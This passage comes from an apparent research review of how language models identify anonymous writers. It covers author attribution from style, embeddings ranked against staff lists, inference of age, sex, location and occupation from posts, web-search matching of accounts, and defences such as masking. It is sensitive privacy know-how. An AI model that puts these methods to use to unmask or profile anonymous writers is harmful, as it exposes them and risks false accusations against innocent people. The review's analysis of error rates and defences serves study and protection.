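Desai and colleagues conclude that an investigator who relies on the strongest model's confident answers will be right almost every time. That is fair for writers like the ones they tested, but it may not hold for others. The 0.3% is a share of all Fable's answers, including the many hesitant ones, so the error rate among its highly confident answers is higher. The 87% also depends on who wrote the texts, because Fable can hardly ever be right about an unknown writer. In a group with more unknown writers, more of its confident answers would be wrong.

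### Tests by individual writers

Several writers had already tried this experiment on themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper described her tests of Claude Opus 4.7 in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument in April 2026. She gave the model 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series, and it named her. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

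Piper then tested texts outside her usual subjects. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to do so. She ran the tests in a private mode with no stored information about her, and a friend got the same result for the first draft on his own computer.

In her view, the models' reasons were often "absolute nonsense". ChatGPT claimed that the college essay was clearly the work of someone who would go on to explain complex policy. Desai and colleagues had a model check the factual claims in four models' explanations of ICML reviews, and it found outside support for 96% of the claims it could assess. The two findings are compatible because a model can state true facts about a writer without having used them to find the name.

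Patrick Stevens, a blogger with a much smaller readership, repeated the experiment with two new paragraphs about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, which he had hardly ever mentioned online. Claude reliably named him, although in a separate chat it said it knew nothing about him. He then tested Claude on someone else's blog post, at that person's request. Claude named the author from a long extract but not from much shorter ones.

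Jeff Kaufman, another blogger, gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini two paragraphs of unpublished blog posts and an email to the board of an organisation, and all three named him each time. Of the texts used in these tests, the email is the closest to internal correspondence. But none of the models recognised him from four drafts of college application essays from 2003, though Piper had been identified from the same kind of text.

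Other results were also mixed. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude named after 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Claude named her after fewer words of a eulogy for her mother. By contrast, Werdmüller's *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* reported that Claude named him from a passage on the technology topics he often covers but not from his short fiction.

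These tests prove that a model can name some authors from unpublished text, including text outside their usual subjects. They can't show how often models succeed, because the writers chose the passages, knew the answer, and were more likely to publish a surprising success than a failure. One person who tested a model on eight of his own texts reported four successes and four failures, and thought the topic mostly explained the successes.

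Information in the user's account can also influence the guess. A reader of The Argument at first couldn't reproduce Piper's result, then noticed that most of the wrong guesses were writers listed in his own saved preferences. When he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Another reader suspected that Claude guesses Piper because its training data shows her trying this test on earlier models. That might explain part of her result, but not why the same model named Stevens, or why later models correctly identified who wrote hundreds of Reddit comments.

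### Buterin's challenge

In mid-2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, risked some of his own anonymity for a public experiment (crypto.news, *Vitalik Buterin challenges AI to unmask his anonymous Ethereum work*). He asked the internet to find a document about Ethereum that he had published without his name this decade. His only hint was that it was of medium importance, and that perhaps 200 to 2,000 Ethereum documents matter as much or more.

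Nobody had publicly confirmed an answer when the article appeared. This is weak evidence that anonymity still holds, because only Buterin could confirm a correct guess, and there is no way to know how hard people tried.

Buterin's task was also the reverse of an employer's, since he named the author and asked for the text. His task is easier in one respect, because few people have left so much public writing for comparison. But a searcher would have to check hundreds or thousands of documents, which raises the same base-rate problem as a long staff list.

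### The argument that only famous writers are exposed

The blogger Mills replied to Piper in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that her results are weak evidence about other people. Piper is well known within a particular niche, and her style is typical of it. Mills thinks a model given a text in that style will tend to guess Piper, and will be right whenever she is the author.

Piper's own tests offer some support for this. When she gave Claude messages by friends who have little public writing, it named other members of the same circle instead, including Piper herself. She took this as a sign of how revealing a group's shared habits of style can be, while Mills thought it showed that the model attributes people's writing to the most similar well-known writer.

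Mills also offered himself as a counterexample. He has blogged under his own name for years and had a Tumblr page for over ten, which he reckons puts him in the top tenth of internet users for public writing. He pasted in a whole recent post, accidentally including his blog's title, and Claude still didn't name him. One of his readers, an academic with hundreds of pages of technical writing online, said Claude was hopeless at recognising his travel writing.

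The models almost never name people with no public writing, which supports Mills on that point. But the data on familiarity don't support the claim that a writer has to be famous. Fable named the username behind 69% of comments by active rather than famous people, those who post more than 500 times a year in one subreddit. It also named the writer for 18% of the stories by people whose books had fewer than 100 ratings on the review site Goodreads. Identification seems to depend on how much of a person's writing was in the training data, and perhaps on how closely that writing resembles the anonymous text. That would explain why a technical author's travel writing is hard to attribute.

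Mills wrote that models might learn to identify ordinary people in a month, a year or a decade. Models are getting better at identifying people who write less, but they can't yet identify people who write nothing else. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 seven weeks apart in the autumn of 2026, and between the two, accuracy on Reddit users with 51 to 200 posts rose from 18% to 33%. For users with no recent activity in the subreddit, the number of comments correctly attributed rose from zero to one out of 47, and that one user may have been active elsewhere on Reddit.

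In April, Piper predicted that within a year or two a company could paste an anonymous review from the employer-rating site Glassdoor into a model and learn who wrote it. By November she had seen the first results from the study by Desai and colleagues, and Weinberg quotes her as writing, "Not everyone should consider themselves deanonymized yet."

### What this means for employees

For now, this method is very unlikely to name an employee who has published nothing. Signed memos on a company server are not normally in a public model's training data, so the model has not learned to link the employee's name to their writing. Even at their highest settings, the models named the user behind at most about 8% of the Reddit comments from unfamiliar accounts, and those comments were all at least 200 words long.

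An employee who often publishes under their own name, especially on the subjects they write about at work, is much easier to identify. The nearest comparison is the ICML reviewers, who also wrote unsigned professional text in a field where many of them publish, and Fable named them more than half the time. An employee who posts just as often under a nickname has some protection, because the model returns the nickname and the employer still has to connect it to a person.

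An employer can also check the model's answer against the staff list and discard any name that isn't on it. If the name is on the list, the answer may deserve more trust than the model's confidence suggests, provided that nothing in the text or the prompt revealed the company. The post about the depot mentions no company, so a wrong guess would be unlikely to name an employee by chance.

But if the post had named the company, or the manager had mentioned it in the prompt, the model might have guessed the best-known writer who works there, much as it named Piper in place of her friends. Suppose a company has 500 employees who post equally often, and ten of them have published enough for a model to identify them from 60% of their anonymous posts. Of 1,000 anonymous posts, the ten would write 20, and the model would name the author of 12. If it also attributed 2% of the other 980 posts to one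 of the ten, it would make about 20 false accusations, and only 38% of its attributions would be correct. If it did so for only one in 1,000 of those posts, 92% would be correct.

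## Experiments with a list of suspects and samples of their writing

An employer can give a model the names of its staff and samples of their signed writing. Researchers have tested how much each helps the model identify an anonymous writer.

### Names without samples

Desai and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Fable 5.2 on 2,000 of the ICML reviews, but told the model to choose from the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible accuracy was 84.1%, because some reviewers had opted out of the public list. Fable therefore picked the right name for about 90% of the reviews whose author was on the list.

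In about two-thirds of the remaining failures (15.9 of 23.9 percentage points), the review's author was missing from the list. An employer whose staff list leaves out contractors would have the same problem.

The list came without writing samples, so Fable still had to rely on information about the reviewers from its training data. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, removed that information by giving three small open models a blog post and candidate labels that revealed nothing about the bloggers. The best of the three, Google's Gemma, was right 43% of the time with three candidates and 8% with 15. Random guessing would give 33% and 7%. The 43% came from only 30 posts, so it may well have been luck.

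### How a model compares an unsigned text with samples

The simplest method gives the model the unsigned text and a signed sample from every candidate at once, and asks it to pick the candidate whose sample seems closest in style. With hundreds of candidates, the samples may be more than a model can read at once. Habib and colleagues tried replacing each sample with a short, model-written description of the author's style, which saved space but reduced accuracy somewhat. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) instead compares the unsigned text with one candidate's writing at a time, and gives the model measurements of the style of both.

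A second method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text. In LISA, the embedding that Habib and colleagues used, each of 768 numbers estimates the probability that the text has a certain trait, such as simple language or a negative tone. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only two traits, and that the post about the depot scores 0.2 for formality and 0.9 for sarcasm. One employee's emails score 0.3 and 0.8, and another's score 0.9 and 0.1. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

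similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

The similarity to the post is 0.99 for the first employee and 0.32 for the second, so the first ranks higher. Of the methods Habib and colleagues compared, a two-step version of this one did best overall. It ranked the candidates on all 768 traits, then reranked the leading ones on a selection of traits.

In most embeddings the separate numbers have no readable meaning, because a model learns them from examples. Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, trained theirs on two texts by each of 197,559 authors. For a text q and another text p by the same author, the training increases this fraction:

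exp(s(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(q, c)/τ)

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, τ is a constant, and the sum covers p and all the texts by other people in the same training batch. The fraction approaches 1 only if q is much closer to p than to anyone else's text. For each author, the researchers chose the two texts least alike in topic so that the model could not succeed by matching subjects.

Embeddings take little compute because the model reads each text only once. An employer with 50 emails from each of 500 people could compute 25,000 embeddings in advance and quickly compare any new post with all of them. A model that reads the post together with a sample is more accurate, but it would have to run 25,000 times for every post. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use embeddings to find the 100 texts closest to the unsigned one, then use a second model to read each of them together with the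 unsigned text and score the pair.

*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) compares texts using the probabilities that a model assigns to words, instead of asking the model to judge authorship. For verification, this worked substantially better than asking models of similar size for a judgment.

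### Picking from a list and verifying a pair

A system that picks an author from a list of suspects only has to rank them, so it names the closest match even if the resemblance is weak. Deciding whether the same person wrote two texts requires a cut-off for how similar they must be.

A method can do well at one task and badly at the other. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 language and embedding models on both, using texts in ten languages. In the ranking task, the best model placed a text by the right author in its top five, out of 21,808 candidate texts, only 26% of the time. In verification, the best model had an equal error rate of 7.6%, meaning that at one cut-off it judged 7.6% of different-author pairs to be by the same author and the same share of same-author pairs to be by different authors.

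At that cut-off, a search through 500 employees would flag about 38 innocent people, even though the verification result sounds much better. The error rate could be far higher for two colleagues who both write in English. If the test pairs follow the benchmark's overall mix of languages, about seven in eight of the different-author pairs are in two different languages, which makes them easy to reject. On the other hand, the leading models in this test were small open models, much weaker than Fable.

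### Early tests with corporate email

The best-known collection of workplace writing is the email of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Huang, Chen and Shu used it in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) to test GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model. They showed the model an unsigned email and one sample from each of 10 or 20 candidates, who always included the author. They also ran the test on blog posts.

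When the instructions listed features of style to examine, such as punctuation, rare words and sarcasm, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right writer out of ten candidates for 90% of the emails and 87% of the blog posts. With 20 candidates, it was right for 80% of the emails and 62.5% of the blog posts. Without guidance on what to examine, its accuracy with ten candidates was 73% on emails and 37% on blog posts. Older methods did worse on the emails, and the best of them was right for 47%.

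The samples were very small. The 90% represents 27 correct answers out of 30, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Memorization may also have helped, since Agarwal and colleagues consider it very likely that most language models saw the Enron emails in training.

Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024), in *AIDBench*, removed the sender and recipient details from emails by 174 Enron employees, but later noticed that some messages still contained identifying information. Huang and colleagues had prepared their emails in much the same way, so the same leak may have improved their results.

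In the main test, a model received one target text and a set of other texts by two, five or ten people. It had to find the texts in the set by the target's author, without being told which ones shared an author. This is harder than an employer's task, because an employer knows who signed each sample.

Their main results on email can't be used to judge how the number of candidate authors affects accuracy. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model, instructions and pool size (two or five authors) that they report, the model's first choice was right exactly 66.7% of the time, with no variation between groups of authors. Such uniform scores from five models look like the result of a fault in the evaluation. A follow-up experiment with slightly different instructions gave more believable results. GPT-4 Turbo's first choice was right 83–100% of the time with two authors and 67–80% with five. Qwen 1.5,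 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 70–80% with two authors to 17–27% with five, which is about as accurate as guessing.

### How accuracy changes as the list grows

The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results for shorter and longer lists of suspects. The first two rows are from Huang and colleagues, and the other three are from Wen and colleagues. Ranges cover results from different versions of the instructions.

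| Texts | Authors on the shorter list | Right | Authors on the longer list | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 10 | 90% | 20 | 80% |
| Blog posts | 10 | 87% | 20 | 62.5% |
| Enron emails (follow-up) | 2 | 83–100% | 5 | 67–80% |
| Research papers | 2 | 80–83% | 5 | 53–70% |
| Blog posts | 2 | 87% | 5 | 80–87% |

Accuracy usually falls as the list of suspects grows, but not at a steady rate. The two studies set up the task too differently for their results to form a single curve. All of these lists are far shorter than a staff list of 500.

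Wen and colleagues also tried a larger search through research papers, using embeddings either alone or to make a shortlist for a language model. Embeddings alone ranked a paper by the right author first 46% of the time among 50 papers and 10% of the time among 200. When the Chinese model Kimi chose from the shortlist, its first choice was right 64% of the time among 50 papers and 50% among 200. Adding Kimi therefore helped much more in the larger search. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, did worse than embeddings alone at both sizes, so adding a language model helps only if the model is good enough.

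Agarwal and colleagues built a system and had it search among tens of thousands of authors. The test texts came from a US intelligence research programme that had people write in several genres, so a query might be instructions for making a curtain tie-back and the matching text a news report on an earthquake. The system placed a text by the right author among its first eight results for 48% of queries in a set of longer texts (median 581 words) and 68% in a set of shorter ones (median 206 words). The two sets differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that shorter texts are easier.

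Ranking the right author among the first eight falls well short of identifying them. Agarwal and colleagues also report the average of 1/rank, which counts a first place as 1, a second place as ½ and so on. The averages were 0.31 and 0.53, so the system ranked the right author first for at most 31% of queries in one set and 53% in the other.

### Changes of topic and short texts

In the same experiment, two ordinary search methods that match texts by content ranked the right author in the top eight less than 1% of the time. Such methods rate texts on different subjects as unrelated, even when the same person wrote them.

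Wen and colleagues deliberately made topic misleading in a test using articles from *The Guardian*. GPT-4 Turbo had to decide which of two articles had the same author as a third. The correct article was on a different topic from the third, while the incorrect one was on the same topic. The model chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On Enron emails, without the misleading topics, it was correct 81% of the time.

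The difference was larger in verification. On the *Guardian* articles, GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 90% when three-quarters of the pairs had the same author, and 46% when only one-quarter did. Most of that fall comes from the smaller share of same-author pairs, since the model's scores imply that it wrongly matched about 16% of the different-author pairs in the first test and 22% in the second. At those rates, a staff list of 500 would produce 80 to 110 false matches. On the Enron emails, the model wrongly matched fewer than 1% of the different-author pairs, but missed more than 60% of the same-author pairs.

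PAN, a series of public competitions in text forensics, has tested authorship verification across different kinds of writing. In PAN's *Authorship Verification 2022* (2022), seven teams entered software to judge whether the same person wrote both texts in each of 22,922 pairs. The texts, by 112 people, were essays, emails, text messages and business memos, and each pair combined two different kinds. Kestemont, Kredens and colleagues, who helped run the task, called it "very hard" because the texts differed in purpose, audience and formality. The best entry combined embeddings with measured features of style.

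This is close to comparing a forum post with signed emails, but the writers were all between 18 and 22 years old (Bevendorff, 2022), so they are a poor match for the staff of a typical company. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) kept the essays and emails but replaced the messages and memos with interviews and transcribed speech. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, includes PAN collections from 2024 to 2026, but these are for a different task, detecting changes of writing style within a document. For corporate email, *STEB* still uses Enron.

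It is hard to tell from these experiments how much short texts reduce accuracy, partly because several of the experiments exclude them. Wen and colleagues discarded short emails, and the shortest texts that Agarwal and colleagues used had 80 words. The 57-word post about the depot would have been too short. *AuthBench* does include posts of that length. Half of its texts are 11 to 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), which may help explain why its ranking results are so low.

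### Real posts by employees

None of the studies reviewed here used real anonymous posts by employees. Wen and colleagues mention anonymous company platforms as one reason for their research, but they didn't test any. The closest substitutes are the ICML reviews and the Enron emails. The emails come from a single company, but they were signed.

The ranking results still give a rough idea of what an employer could learn. Suppose a system puts the author among its first eight names 48% of the time, as Agarwal and colleagues' system did with longer texts. Each of the eight would then have an average chance of 6% of being the author. For a staff of 500, that is 30 times the base rate, so the employer could use the shortlist to decide where to look for other evidence. But in about half of all searches, all eight people on the list would be innocent, and in the other half, at least seven would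 be.

An employer might get better results than these. It has far fewer than tens of thousands of candidates to consider, and it may have hundreds of emails from each, while Huang and colleagues gave the model one sample per candidate. It could also use a stronger model, since none of these tests gave signed samples to a model as capable as Fable.

Other differences would make the employer's results worse. Its anonymous posts may be much shorter than the test texts, and its candidates share jargon and subjects.

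An employer could measure a system's error rate on its own staff by testing it on their signed forum posts with the names removed. But people may write differently when they expect to stay anonymous, so the system could make more errors on anonymous posts.

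## Experiments on inferring personal facts from text

Even when a model can't name a writer, it may be able to infer facts about them, and an employer can look for staff who fit those facts in its own records. Suppose this invented post appears on the internal forum of a company with 2,000 employees:

> I was stuck on the tram outside Haymarket for forty minutes this morning. It's the tattie holidays and it isn't even my week to have them, so I needed the afternoon off, and the new leave system wouldn't load. I had faster dial-up when I was revising for my Highers.

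The writer never states a city, a family situation or an age, but the post suggests all three. Several cities have a Haymarket, including Edinburgh and Sydney, but "tattie holidays" is a Scottish name for the October school break, which points to Edinburgh. Someone who has "them" only some weeks is probably a separated parent. Scottish pupils usually take their Highers exams at about 17, and British homes mostly used dial-up internet between about 1996 and 2005, so in 2026 the writer is probably between 38 and 47.

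A language model can draw the same conclusions because its training text links each phrase to places, school systems and periods. Any of these conclusions could be wrong. Haymarket is also a railway station, so the writer may live in Fife and change there. "Them" could refer to grandchildren, and a younger writer from a remote village may have had dial-up for years longer than most people.

### Real profiles, labelled by readers

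Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal facts from text. They collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016, and had nine models guess up to eight facts about each user. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time.

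The researchers read the Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer, with help from the subreddit names and, in harder cases, web searches. The models saw only the comments. Nobody asked the users for the true answers, so the 85.5% figure measures agreement with careful human readers. If a clue misled the readers and the model in the same way, the model's wrong answer would count as correct. Because the readers' labels were the answer key, the study also can't show whether GPT-4 is better or worse than people at this task.

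The labelling took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile. Staab and colleagues estimate that a model would do the work at one hundredth of the cost and in 1/240 of the time.

The accuracy figure covers only facts that the readers thought they could infer. They were at least "quite certain" of 1,066 labels, about two per person out of a possible eight. Each profile had 11 comments on average, so a single post would usually reveal even fewer facts, although the post about Haymarket is unusually informative.

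### AutoProfiler and invented profiles

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four model-based agents. One plans the work, one downloads a user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal facts, and one checks them against the profile so far. AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds to profile a Twitter user, at a cost of 59 cents, while a person needed about an hour to do the same.

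AutoProfiler's best-known result, 85–92% accuracy, measures how often GPT-4 could name a celebrity from the finished profile, not how often the inferred facts were correct. Du and colleagues took tweets from the 100 most-followed individual accounts on Twitter, masked names and places, and had AutoProfiler write the profiles using five models in turn. They then told GPT-4 that each profile described a well-known public figure and asked who it was. When GPT-5 wrote the profiles, accuracy rose to 95%. As with naming an author from memory, this result depends on the model's familiarity with the person.

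On Twitter, 82–91% of the inferred facts were correct. For celebrities, a separate copy of GPT-4 judged each fact against information about the person from its training. For 20 privacy researchers and 100 PhD students, the authors checked the facts against public web pages.

They had no such answers for the 250 Reddit users they profiled. Two of the authors judged 1,000 of the inferred facts and accepted every one that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. This suggests that the facts followed from the posts, but not that they were true.

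Using invented people solves this problem because researchers choose the facts about them. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) introduced SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 comments that language models wrote while playing 300 invented people. Human readers checked the labels, and people could not tell the comments from real ones. The comments may still be easier for a model to interpret than real ones, since another model wrote them from a short list of facts.

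The table compares GPT-4 on the real Reddit profiles with AutoProfiler, running on GPT-5, on the invented ones.

| Fact | Real profiles (Staab and colleagues) | Invented profiles (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 96% |
| Place of birth | 93% | 95% |
| Relationship status | 92% | 93% |
| Location | 86% | 90% |
| Age | 78% | 85% |
| Occupation | 72% | 98% |
| Education | 68% | 84% |
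| Income | 63% | 79% |

Income was the hardest fact to guess in both tests, followed by education. With Llama 3, a weaker open model, AutoProfiler guessed income correctly only half the time.

Occupation would be the most useful fact to many employers, but the two results for it differ widely. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) had four models guess people's occupations from 50 tweets per person, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek did worse when the job categories were narrower. An employer needs narrow categories, because a logistics company learns little from "works in logistics".

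### Real profiles, labelled by their owners

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), the strongest test from that year, checked inferences against the age and sex that 208 Reddit users had displayed beside their usernames. The researchers removed comments that stated either fact directly, leaving about 450 per user, and ran three methods on the same model, GPT-4o.

The simplest method, which gives the model all of a user's comments at once, was right 92% of the time. GraphProfiler, which first organises the comments into a network of linked facts, was right 85% of the time. AutoProfiler scored only 57%, mainly because it finished just 144 of the 208 users. Among the users for whom all three methods gave an answer, the simple method scored 95%, GraphProfiler 85% and AutoProfiler 82%. On SynthPAI, the three were within about two points of each other, although Du and colleagues had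 reported that AutoProfiler clearly beat the simple method. A manager who pastes text into a chatbot may therefore do as well as someone with a specialised system.

The scoring was lenient. An age range counted as correct if it included the true age, and on SynthPAI a correct country could count as a correct location. A guess of "Britain" would not help a company identify an anonymous writer among its staff if they all work there.

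All of these users had written far more than one post, and the amount of text matters a great deal. Du and colleagues searched the networking site LinkedIn for people who matched the facts AutoProfiler had inferred about Reddit users. The search left 88 profiles for users with fewer than 300 comments, but only 10 for users with more than 800. For the ten users whose facts seemed most identifying, it left between one and five profiles each. The researchers could not independently confirm that any of these profiles belonged to the Reddit user in question.

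### Four facts and a staff list

Suppose a model infers from the Haymarket post that the writer is a woman between 38 and 47, works in Edinburgh and is a separated parent. The company then filters its staff records by each inference.

| Inferred fact | Share of staff who fit | People left |
|---|---|---|
| (Everyone) | | 2,000 |
| Works in Edinburgh | 1/10 | 200 |
| Woman | 1/2 | 100 |
| Separated parent | 1/8 | 12.5 |
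| Aged 38–47 | 1/5 | 2.5 |

Four ordinary facts narrow the candidates to two or three people, but the author is among them only if all four inferences are right. If each is right 85% of the time, the chance of that is 0.85<sup>4</sup>, or 52%. In the other 48% of searches, nobody left on the list wrote the text. Using the accuracies that Staab and colleagues found for these four facts, instead of a flat 85%, raises the chance that the author is on the list only to 60%.

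Both calculations treat the clues as independent, but the four facts can be correlated, just as "whilst" and "practise" can. People with school-age children, for example, are often around 40. If half of the separated parents are in that age range, instead of a fifth, the filters leave about six people.

The model's mistakes may not be independent either. The author would pass all four filters 85% of the time if the mistakes always occurred together, and 40% of the time if they never did.

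The only employee who fits the profile is not necessarily the author. Suppose the author is certainly on the staff list and has a 52% chance of fitting the profile, while each innocent employee has a 1 in 800 chance. The chance that no innocent employee fits is 8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 21%. A search therefore leaves only the author about 4% of the time (0.52 × 0.08) and only one innocent employee about 10% of the time (0.48 × 0.21), so a sole remaining employee has only a 30% chance of being the author. If two people remain, each has a 23% chance, and if three remain, each has a 19% chance.

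Like a shortlist from a style test, these names are leads, not grounds for an accusation. An employee who fails a filter could also still be the author. If the model is right about the city 85% of the time, there is a 15% chance that the author is among the 1,800 people who work elsewhere. Each of them is about one sixth as likely to be the author as before the filter was applied.

### Guesses that rest on stereotypes

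Nothing in the Haymarket post shows that a woman wrote it. A model might guess so only because the writer arranges childcare.

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested how often models make such guesses. They gave 18 models 212 questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, that contain no information about the person asking. They then asked the models for the person's gender, race, education, social status and type of area. The correct response was that the text doesn't show any of these. GPT-5 almost always gave that response, but GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 almost always guessed.

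Most models' guesses leaned towards male, White, urban, well-off and highly educated. In their explanations, the models associated technical language with men, and care, empathy and planning with women. No real people had asked the questions, so the study couldn't measure an error rate. Its instructions also encouraged guessing. When Panda and colleagues told the models to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared.

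A filter based on a stereotype removes the people who don't fit it. If a separated father wrote the Haymarket post, the filter would remove him and the company would question only separated mothers. If a woman wrote a technical complaint about a server, the company might look only among the men. If the guess about sex is right half the time and the other three guesses are each right 85% of the time, the author remains on the list after all four filters in only 31% of searches.

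Guesses about nationality can go wrong in the same way. A Polish parent whose children attend school in Edinburgh might also write "tattie holidays", and someone educated in India or Australia might write "whilst". An employer that took these words as signs of a Scottish or English writer would suspect the wrong people. The closest evidence on this is GPT-4's 93% accuracy on place of birth, but that figure is based on 41 labels, and the readers who supplied them may have made the same assumptions as the model.

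*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models could infer age from text. Six models had to match three short handwritten answers to a question about happiness to their writers: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right. The boy's answer is the most formal, and the man's, which mentions ice hockey tickets, is the most casual.

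Claude Fable 5 got 94% right and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. DeepSeek V4 got 23% right, though its stated confidence averaged 88%, and it assigned the boy's answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials. When the models had to estimate the boy's age without a list of options, even Fable was right only 26% of the time. These results show that formal writing can make a young person seem older, but they can't show how often models misjudge age, because the test used only three texts, all of which run against the stereotype.

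Background information reduced one model's accuracy. Fable fell from 94% to 69% when Lee said that the answers came from a community-college exam. She suggests the model used the description of the setting as a clue about the people in it, though she didn't test this. A manager who tells a model which department's forum a post came from could cause a similar error.

Being able to identify stereotyping does not prevent a model from making errors. DeepSeek made the most errors, yet after it was given the right answers, it referred to stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than any other model.

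Demographics may also affect who is blamed when an investigator compares writing samples. *Unfair Mistakes on Social Media* (2025) examined this among long-term Reddit users. According to Lee's summary, it found no measurable bias when the true author was among the candidates, but when the true author was missing, the person wrongly identified tended to share the author's demographic characteristics. If a contractor who isn't on the staff list writes a post, suspicion could therefore fall on employees of the same age, sex or background.

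### Removing the clues

Even if a cautious writer deleted the word "Haymarket", the post would still mention a tram and a Scottish school holiday, which together point to Edinburgh, the only Scottish city with trams.

Staab and colleagues measured this effect with a commercial tool from Microsoft that masks places, people, organisations, dates and numbers. The tool reduced GPT-4's accuracy on location from 86% to 55%. Masking helped most with the facts that readers had found easiest to infer, where accuracy across five kinds of fact fell from 85% to 44%. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 62% for the few facts they had found hardest, because the clues were in the context rather than in words the tool would mask.

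Later tools have the same weakness. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation*, tested several on court judgments and short synthetic online texts, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 infer personal facts from the anonymized versions. In the judgments, one tool masked 99.7% of direct identifiers, such as names, but protected only 33% of the personal facts.

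The best method on the online texts protected 87%. It uses one model to infer facts and identify the clues, rewrites those clues, and repeats the process. Paraphrasing, which mainly disguises style, protected far less on average.

The repeated rewriting was designed to protect one person per text. In the court judgments, it usually left other people more exposed than that person, by up to 11 percentage points. Similarly, an employee who carefully disguises themselves in a complaint could leave in details that identify a colleague.

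Writers are also poor at recognizing which details reveal personal facts. Wang and Feamster (2026) surveyed 240 people in the US for *Beyond PII* and found that they did little better than chance at judging what a model could infer from a piece of text.

Finding and deleting revealing posts could help users hide personal facts, but only partly, because people reveal the same fact more than once. GraphProfiler cites the posts behind each inference, typically about 3% of a Reddit user's comments. Khan and colleagues deleted the cited comments for users whose age or sex the system had inferred correctly, and it still got 73% of those facts right. When they deleted the same number of random comments instead, it got 88% right. They note that other defences, such as the one in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), rewrite a user's history without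 identifying which posts revealed the fact.

A writer can replace a clue with a false one instead of removing it. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, did this to medical case descriptions, changing "she" to "he", "wife" to "husband" and so on. The change misled the model about the patient's sex in 74% of cases, and it scored better on common measures of privacy than deleting the words. But the information was still there. When the researchers told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%.

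A false clue can also harm other people. If the father who wrote the Haymarket post had called himself a mum, he would have been harder to find, but the company would have had more reason to suspect the separated mothers in its Edinburgh office.

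## Experiments that match accounts by what people write about

An employee who complains about work on an outside site often uses a nickname there and a real name on LinkedIn. Facts in the posts can connect the two accounts. Lermen and colleagues tested how well language models make such connections, first by letting a model search the web and then by building a procedure that compares tens of thousands of accounts.

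### A model with a search engine

Truly anonymous accounts make a poor test because nobody can check the answer. The web-search test therefore used 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed anything that would lead a search engine straight to the person, such as a personal website or username. It kept institutions, cities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. A model with web access then looked for someone who fitted the description.

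The researchers repeated the test on two small groups of Reddit users and on a set of interviews with scientists.

| People | Number | Right name | Wrong name | No name | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% |
| Reddit users in academic forums | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% |
| Reddit users who wanted comments on their CVs | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% |
| Scientists interviewed for Anthropic | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% |

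(The published counts for Hacker News leave one profile unexplained.)

The model identified 67% of the Hacker News users but only 25% of the people who wanted comments on their CVs, the group most similar to employees complaining about work. Lermen and colleagues think this is because many people in the CV group discussed software jobs in general terms, without mentioning an employer or a project. The 90% precision for this group is based on only ten names, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

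At $1 to $4 per profile, each correct name cost $1.50 to $6 for the Hacker News users and $4 to $16 for the CV group. The web searches cost less than $2,000 in total. These prices don't include the time a person needs to check each name.

### Interviews with scientists

The interviews are the only texts in the table that were redacted to protect the speakers. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work.

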